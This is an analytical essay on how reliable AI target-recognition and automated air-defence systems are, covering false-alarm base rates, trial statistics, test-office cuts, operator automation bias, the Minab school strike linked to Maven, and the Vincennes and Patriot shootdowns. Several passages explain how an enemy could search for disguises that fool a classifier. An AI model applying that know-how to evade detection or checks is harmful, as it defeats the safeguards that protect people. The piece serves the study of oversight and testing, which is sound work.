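A classifier can perform exactly as it did in testing and still produce mostly false alarms if few of the objects it classifies are hostile.

Suppose an air-defence system is following 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It raises 19 true alarms (95 per cent of 20) and about 20 false ones (2 per cent of 980), so an operator who sees an alarm should give it roughly even odds of being real. In general, if h is the hostile fraction, s the fraction of hostiles caught and f the fraction of harmless objects wrongly flagged,

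share of alarms that are true = hs / [hs + (1 − h)f]

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 18.0 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10.0 | 98% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A crew that trains in exercises where half the tracks are hostile will learn, correctly, that alarms are nearly always right. If it then goes on watch in a tense but peaceful month, with one hostile track in a thousand, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. The share of false alarms falls in a large raid, when hostile tracks make up more of the total. But even in the bottom row, the system flags ten harmless objects, any of which could be an airliner.

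Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the system raises an alarm. If this cut the false-flag rate to 0.2 per cent and the catch rate to 80 per cent, the system would detect 16 of the 20 hostile tracks and raise only 2 false alarms, but it would miss four attackers instead of one. Adding a second sensor works better if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the second sensor confirmed 95 per cent of the true alarms raised at the original threshold and only 10 per cent of the false ones, 18 true alarms and 2 false ones would remain. Independence is hard to achieve because the same fog or row of buildings can cause errors in two cameras at once.

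Published false-alarm figures also depend on how many targets the test images contain. The main test collection that Lenhard and colleagues used has roughly one drone for every frame of video. On it, their reference detector missed 54 per cent of the drones, and only 3 per cent of its alarms were false, or about 1.4 false alarms per 100 frames. If only one frame in 100 contained a drone, which may be a generous assumption for a camera guarding an air base, and false alarms came at the same rate, about three quarters of all alarms would be false. The false share can also rise when the training data differ from the test data. When the researchers ran detectors trained on other collections on the same test videos, up to 76 per cent of alarms were false, even with a drone in nearly every frame.

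### What clean trials can prove

Suppose a system goes through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean trials therefore rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent, and 300 rule out a rate above 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, and if one trial fails along the way they need about 4,700 in all.

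Three thousand trials are easy to run with stored images and close to impossible with live missiles. If a programme fires 30 interceptors and every one hits, those trials alone still can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. Engineers can also draw on their understanding of a rocket motor's physics and test its parts separately, and they can check a simple run-time monitor (a small program that overrides a complex one) almost line by line. A learned classifier has no parts that anyone can inspect in this way, so confidence in it depends much more on trials.

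It is hard to count how many independent trials a video test set contains. The thermal test collection has 70,214 test frames, but they come from only 60 video sequences, and consecutive frames of a drone crossing a roof are very similar. If a detector made no mistakes on any of them, treating each frame as a trial would give an upper bound on its error rate of 3/70,214, or about 1 in 23,000. Treating each sequence as a trial would give 3/60, or 1 in 20. The right bound lies somewhere between, probably much nearer 1 in 20.

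Testers must also draw the trials from the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the system will meet in use. Testing every combination of four kinds of weather, four kinds of background and three cameras, at 3,000 trials each, would take 144,000 trials. Testers can pool some combinations if they have good reason to think the system performs similarly in them, but the camera experiment suggests caution about assuming so.

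Repeated tuning can also make a weapon worse in conditions where it isn't tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment that improves its test results may fit it more closely to Europe and make it perform worse in the tropics.

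### Why an adaptive enemy and a new model both spoil the evidence

Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so a failure rate measured on randomly sampled vehicles may not hold in battle. Suppose a classifier fails on 1 in 1,000 of the ways a hostile vehicle might look. Testers who sample appearances at random will correctly report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the enemy finds an appearance that defeats the classifier and paints every vehicle that way, the failure rate in battle will approach 100 per cent.

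The calculation testers use to estimate a failure rate also applies to an enemy searching for failures. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an enemy who tries 3,000 independent disguises has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. It could try most of them without real vehicles, using a captured weapon or a similar model it trained itself. However, the enemy has to be able to see which disguise succeeded, and the disguise has to keep working from other angles and in other light. Even with these limits, a clean statistical record gives a commander better evidence about the risk of accidental failure than about the risk from deliberate attack.

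Retraining is the natural response to a new disguise, but it weakens the evidence from earlier tests because the 3,000 clean trials were run on a model with different weights. It can also make the detector worse at recognizing other disguises. When Stein and colleagues added artificial camouflage from one image generator to the training set, the detector's score on netting rose from 60 to 70, but its score on patterned multi-spectral covers fell from 75 to 67. A tester who checked only netting would have missed the decline. These scores are averages over three runs with a fair amount of scatter, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

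Earlier test evidence keeps some of its value after a model is updated. In the same experiments, scores on plain vehicles stayed between 85.6 and 87.7 across the best mixtures, about where they began, so the detector kept most of its ability. Developers can also rerun all their stored images overnight. Live trials are the bottleneck, because a force that updates its model every month and wants 3,000 new field trials each time has to run about 100 a day.

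### Who does the testing in the United States

The American office that is supposed to judge such evidence independently has shrunk. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a run of failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run their own trials, and this office reviews the plans and reports on the results. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut by more than half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his argument that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that the office then planned to oversee 152 programmes, down from 251 the year before.

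The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has examined the effects of the reorganisation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require the testing office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, which are likely to include many AI-enabled weapons. GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, quotes GAO's warning about weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

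More reductions may follow, as the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office also removed all its public reports from its website in August, and two members of Congress objected, saying that publishing safety findings was one of the office's main purposes.

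Other decisions support testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that the White House memorandum of June 2026 orders common methods for testing and validating national-security AI, along with a dedicated test range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also lists independent evaluation. Common methods would help, because at present one contractor's "95 per cent accurate" may rest on a different definition and an easier set of images than another's. But the government is asking for fewer people to apply these methods.

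The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would give the shrunken test office the new job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That is the right standard, but testing to it takes much more staff time than checking a contractor's score on stored images, so the bill is hard to reconcile with the budget request.

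The same draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses is valuable because they are much more common than disasters. If a system wrongly marks a friendly aircraft as hostile 50 times for every time it fires on one, engineers who record only the shootings will take years to find a pattern they could have found in months by recording every misidentification.

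To be useful, each entry must record the model version, the sensor data and the conditions. The repository would also need a count of uneventful uses, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone. Most of it would have to stay secret, since it would in effect give enemy intelligence services a list of disguises that work. The public and most of Congress could not check the records themselves, so it would be more important for a well-staffed independent office to have access.

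### How much engineers can recover

Fairly modest amounts of new data restore much of the lost performance, which is the strongest evidence for optimism. In the Dutch infrared experiments, adding at most a few thousand real infrared images from the new settings raised the score from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar collection and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the low-altitude one. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that required even less annotation. It adapted detectors trained to find cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand to work in Utah, using labels that recorded only whether each Utah image contained a vehicle. One detector's score rose from 62.9 to 75.4. An army in contact with the enemy collects such images every day, and Maven was repaired for Ukraine in the same way.

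Simulation helps prepare detectors for new conditions before fighting starts. Eker and colleagues turned ordinary colour photographs of the new settings into artificial infrared images, and the best mixtures achieved about 60 to 70 per cent of the improvement that real infrared images would have brought. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports fewer missed drones and fewer false alarms after training with simulated weather and seasons. Simulation can also produce the same scene in light, moderate and heavy fog, so testers can find the point at which a detector starts to fail, which real recordings rarely allow.

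*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) explains that detectors trained on artificial images often do markedly worse on real ones, because the two differ in sensor behaviour and clutter, among other things. Simulators are also limited to the tricks their programmers have imagined.

Live trials against an adversarial team address that last problem. The testers give skilled people the weapon, some time and a budget, and ask them to fool it. This measures how much effort it takes to make the weapon fail, rather than how often it fails. If ten experts search for a month and find no way to fool it within their budget, an enemy will probably need more people, time or money. If they succeed in an afternoon, random trials without a failure should not reassure anyone, however many there were. The team can also attack each retrained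 model where the previous one was weakest, which takes far fewer trials than starting again.

All these remedies take time, which is a particular problem for denial. A force that has been fighting for a year has the enemy's current vehicles and decoys in its training set, whereas a force that has spent that year deterring an attack has only peacetime images and guesses. The deterring force's classifiers will be least reliable in the opening raid, when the defence matters most and an intelligent attacker will use whatever it has kept hidden. Rapid correction therefore seems a better reason to trust these systems in a long war than in the first days of one.

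### Open water, open sky and cluttered ground

Where a weapon operates may matter as much as how its makers trained it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. The thermal-camera results fit at least the first half of his argument. These are the figures for the reference detector, by background:

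| Background | Drones missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

These misses are counted per frame. A camera that takes 25 frames a second gets many chances to detect each drone, so a real system would miss fewer drones than this. The improvement would be smaller than if each frame were an independent chance, because a drone that blends into a wall in one frame usually blends into it in the next. The detector missed nearly two thirds of the drones in scenes with buildings, even though such scenes made up 43 per cent of its training frames. *UAV-DETR* (2026), which tests a different design on ordinary camera images, reports that its detector also missed drones against city buildings and that it mistook birds for drones.

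Ramos's experience complicates the comparison with people. In Afghanistan in 2009, he had radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all pointing to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that a machine might usefully have flagged the contradictions but should not have made the decision. One could also conclude that a classifier should be judged against the human error rate in the same conditions, but nobody seems to have measured that rate with anything like 3,000 trials.

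Much denial work takes place over water and in the air, where plain backgrounds make targets easier to recognise. This advantage is smaller near the things worth defending. A drone that crosses 50 kilometres of open sea may spend its last kilometre in front of cranes and apartment blocks, and an attacker who knows how the cameras perform will choose a route that exploits their weaknesses.

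## Whether human supervisors can catch errors in time

Armed forces usually respond to doubts about target recognition by putting a person in charge of the software. That person either approves each attack in advance or watches and stops the bad ones. Both arrangements fail if the person has too little time, and they can fail even with plenty of time if the person has nothing to check the software's answer against.

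### The time a veto takes

To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and give the command. The command then has to reach the weapon and take effect. If t₁ to t₅ are the times these five steps take, and T is the time from the mistake to the impact, a veto works only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

A self-guiding drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour hits its target 36 seconds after locking on from a kilometre away. Suppose it has locked on to a civilian lorry, and its radio link still works. The times below are illustrative.

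| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice that the drone has locked on to something odd | 12 |
| Understand that it is a civilian lorry | 6 |
| Decide to abort | 3 |
| Press the button | 1 |
| The command arrives and the drone turns away | 3 |
| Total | 25 |

The supervisor succeeds with 11 seconds to spare. If the drone locks on at 300 metres instead, it hits in 11 seconds. The veto then comes too late even if the supervisor notices at once, because the other four steps take 13 seconds. If a jammer blocks the link, the last step never finishes.

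Even when the average total time is below T, some interventions will come too late. The time to notice an error probably varies most, since the supervisor may be looking at another screen. If that time averages 12 seconds but follows an exponential distribution, as random waits often do, the supervisor notices within the 23 seconds available about 85 per cent of the time, and roughly one mistaken attack in seven goes ahead.

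The deadline is earlier for a gun because nobody can recall a shell, but a veto can still stop later attacks. If a gun is wrongly engaging a new object every 10 seconds, a supervisor who needs 25 seconds to veto will be too late for the first three attacks but will prevent the rest. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the three objects were, since firing on gulls does far less harm than firing on aircraft.

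A slow supervisor lets real attackers through if a weapon needs approval to fire, but fails to stop mistaken shots if the weapon fires unless someone intervenes. A force's choice between these arrangements therefore partly determines which error its tired crews will make.

### How many machines one person can watch

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines one operator can handle with a formula called fan-out:

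fan-out = N / I + 1

If each drone can be left alone for 60 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one operator can supervise seven drones. After spending 10 seconds on the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds to help the other six before the first needs attention again.

The number of drones one operator can supervise falls quickly when conditions get worse. Jamming and unfamiliar surroundings shorten the time a drone can be left alone, and an operator who switches between drones needs a few seconds to remember what each one was doing.

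| Situation | Time alone | Time per intervention | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 60 s | 10 s | 7 |
| The same, with 5 s to switch attention | 60 s | 15 s | 5 |
| Decoys and patchy communications | 20 s | 15 s | 2 |
| Close fight | 10 s | 20 s | 1 |

Even these figures hold only if the machines need help at different times, and an attack can make them all need it at once. Suppose all seven drones lock on to doubtful targets in the same second, each 36 seconds from impact. An alarm removes the delay in noticing, but the operator still needs 10 seconds for each drone, and each command takes 3 seconds to work. The operator stops the first drone after 13 seconds, the second after 23 and the third after 33, but the other four hit their targets.

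Simultaneous alarms are likely when the drones share a classifier, because one decoy design or one bank of fog can confuse all of them at once. A force that sets its crew sizes by the quiet-patrol figure will then have less than half the operators it needs. It could program the drones to break off when nobody answers, but an enemy who learns that rule can defeat the drones by triggering more alarms than the operators can answer.

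### What experiments on automation bias have measured

Even with enough time, a supervisor may accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described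 the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

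A changed answer isn't always a sign of bias, because the advice may have been right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, where guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

The closest thing to a military test is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

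The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model. These estimates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a supervisor will follow wrong advice.

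The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. It probably overestimates aversion. The paper says it selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds before that selection, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answers.

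The difference in following wrong advice looks more solid, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and no lives depended on their answers.

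Two features of the design probably make supervision look easier than it is. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting screen may show the machine's label from the start. The experiment also could measure only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission matter a great deal to someone watching an automatic gun.

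Reliable software can make supervisors more likely to miss errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a shift, from software that errs once in a thousand times, will encounter a mistake about once every 20 shifts, and the error-free shifts in between are poor preparation for catching it.

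### What training and better screens can do

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets responded to information about testing, changing their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour is encouraging, because it is what a trainer wants. West Point does teach its students about AI, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it is weak evidence that the teaching produced this behaviour.

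The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that brief training might make a crew defer more to the AI if it moves them from no knowledge to a little. However, the curve compares different people at one moment, and nobody in the study took a course.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on interface design. The most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A screen could, for instance, ask the operator to classify an object before showing the software's label. This takes extra seconds, so it suits a planning cell much better than a ship under missile attack.

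Commanders could directly measure how well supervisors catch errors by planting some. Airport baggage scanners already insert fictional images of weapons to check whether screeners are paying attention. A targeting cell could put known schools and clinics into its practice lists and count how many the staff reject. If commanders have a separate estimate of the error rate, they could also compare it with the rejection rate on real lists. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the staff reject only 1 per cent of all recommendations, at least nine errors in ten get through.

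### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System on a very large scale. Built by the data company Palantir, it is a decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve) that grew out of Maven, a programme mainly for image analysis. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The campaign was an attack, but a force defending a coast would use similar software to find missile launchers and landing ships.

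Air Force Times reports that Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies what they show, and drafts plans for strikes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets and drafts legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

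US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all could do little more than read the titles. But many people can check a list of fixed targets at once, and 125 analysts each working an eight-hour shift could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. They can also start checking months before the war. Whether such checks happen depends on staffing, and Maven appeals to militaries partly because it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 20 people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

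On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, many of them children, range from 157, in a United Nations mission's report, to about 180. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

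In most accounts, officials and former officials blame old information. Sources told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency material. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officers and others familiar with the campaign also blamed people rather than software. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the building was an approved target listed as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target but did not know whether the missile had missed it or planners had confused the two buildings.

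The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, somebody had noticed the change, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

Other reports describe a larger role for software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, retired US general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. President Trump said in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an Associated Press investigation.

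Apart from Trump's, these explanations are mostly compatible. An old database entry could have led Maven to recommend the building, and an officer could have approved the recommendation because nothing on the screen contradicted it. The claim about old data has the widest support, although much of that support comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want to protect a programme or a colleague. It is still unclear whether Maven moved the site up the list, what the approving officer could see, and how long that officer looked at it, but system logs should show all three.

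EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike was still unpublished on 23 October, which left the role of AI unresolved. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command then held on to it. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes the head of Central Command as saying on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Members of Congress demanded its release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

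If the accounts that the data was outdated are right, even a full day for the final approval would not have helped, because the officer would have seen the same wrong entry. Catching the error required a source outside the target database, and the school's own website would have been enough. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

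In July, three members of the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That may be the wrong test, because a printed list drawn from the same outdated database involves no AI and would have confirmed the mistake, while an automated comparison with a public map might have caught it. The source should be independent of whatever produced the recommendation, whether or not the source uses AI.

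Fewer people are now available for such checks. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre by about 90 per cent in February and Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one. Nobody has shown that any of those who left would have reviewed the Minab target.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both statements can be true, because the person who gives the order may be unable to tell a good recommendation from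 a bad one.

The hearing was probably the one listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body, and its witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two academic or policy institutes. Rights groups have good reason to stress the dangers, and no serving officer or weapons maker was listed. Still, a rate of one target every 86 seconds supports their warning, at least where a few people approve the targets.

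David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain" and AI controlling it. Even when a human has formal authority to approve the AI's output, the two are hard to tell apart if that person never rejects anything. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the output of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, as though it were a human decision.

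The Lavender case is disputed. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use followed the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On this account, the operators may have been following orders, in which case training against automation bias would not have changed the outcome. The commanders' choice of threshold was the decision that mattered, so any review of human control should cover that choice as well as the operators' final approval.

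### What a fair comparison with people would be

Defenders of these systems reply that people also misidentify targets without help from a machine. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, authorised fire on the wrong position in 2009 despite having air support, working radios and experienced soldiers. He was twenty hours into a firefight, his platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke was drifting across the ridge. A mistaken US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children. Lawfare cites it alongside Minab to argue that the fault lies with the Defense Department, not with the use of AI.

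People can also go wrong by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but it doesn't establish that machine aid reduces mistakes, because a list of human errors, like a list of machine errors, doesn't give an error rate. A fair trial would give the same recorded situations, with the same time limit and the same smoke, to people alone, the software alone, people using the software and people advised by a human analyst. The last group is needed because cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human adviser (6.1 per cent of the time) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

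Published figures allow a rough, partial comparison. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but the figures illustrate how a less accurate adviser can still be useful.

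Suppose the analyst is right on 84 per cent of objects, the software is right on 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on about 50 per cent of objects, only the analyst on about 34 per cent, only the software on about 10 per cent, and neither on about 6 per cent. An analyst who always defers to the software drops to 60 per cent accuracy, while one who always ignores it stays at 84. Rechecking each object on which they disagree could raise accuracy to as much as 94 per cent if the second look always found the right answer.

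There would be at least 430 disagreements in every thousand objects. At five minutes each, second looks would take about 36 hours of work, which a planning cell can divide among several analysts. A crew with 16 seconds before its last useful shot has no time for a five-minute second look. In Ramos's firefight there may have been time to act on a software warning, though perhaps not much.

A fair comparison also has to include the number of mistakes, not just the error rate. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 4 per cent to 2 but lets a force strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from 4 a day to 20. A commander could argue that the other 980 strikes destroy launchers that would have killed people elsewhere. That may be true in a particular war, but it can't be determined from an accuracy score.

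## What automated air defences have done in combat

Air defence is the closest thing to a long field trial of automated denial. Crews have used partly automatic missile systems in combat since the 1980s, and an official inquiry usually follows when a system fires at the wrong aircraft. The inquiries vary in quality because the force that fired has often investigated itself and kept much of the evidence secret. But the better ones draw on recorded data, which makes it possible to compare what the sensors showed with what the crew believed.

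### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that had just left Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, for Dubai. About 290 people died. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's system of radar, computers and missiles for defending a fleet. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between detection and impact, largely from the ship's data tapes. The tapes differ sharply from what crew members reported at the time or remembered afterwards.

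| Just before firing | On the data tapes | According to crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code, seen briefly and taken for an F-14 fighter's |
| Height | Above 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

The military code came from an operator's mistake in using the equipment. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The operator selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his IFF set kept receiving replies from the area over the airport while the aircraft flew away from it. Bandar Abbas is also a military airfield, and radio signals travelled unusually far that day, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground. The ship's main computer, which matched replies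 to tracks automatically, never assigned a military code to the airliner.

Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. A petty officer called them out again and again, by the end shouting, although his display would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress bends new information to fit what he already expects. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without checking the readout in front of him. (One sailor's figure of 7,800 feet has a grim explanation. The airliner did pass through that height, falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.)

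The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action, and he decided to fire on the aircraft less than four minutes after first hearing of it. He had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away but held off. One officer said it might be a commercial flight. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but some addressed an "Iranian F-14" on a military frequency, and the airline pilot was probably too busy with his climb to monitor the civilian frequency.

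Checking the altitude readout might have prevented the shot. Aegis could not show live altitude on the captain's large screens, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended adding that option and making the IFF set follow the selected aircraft. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was closing on the ship and not answering. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired had he relied only on his computers.

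The main fault on the ship therefore lay with the crew, who unknowingly overruled the correct output of the automated part of the system. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle, though he was judging his own side's decision to fire.

At least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's air-traffic centre in one week that month, a pace of about 92,000 a year. US warships had been escorting tankers in the Gulf since 1987. One mistaken shot in that much traffic is a low rate, though not every flight came near a warship.

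### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The most useful inquiry is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises how an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, killing two British airmen, and it lists failings on both the American and British sides.

The Tornado had begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The battery's software matched its flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

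Several things would have prevented the shot. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

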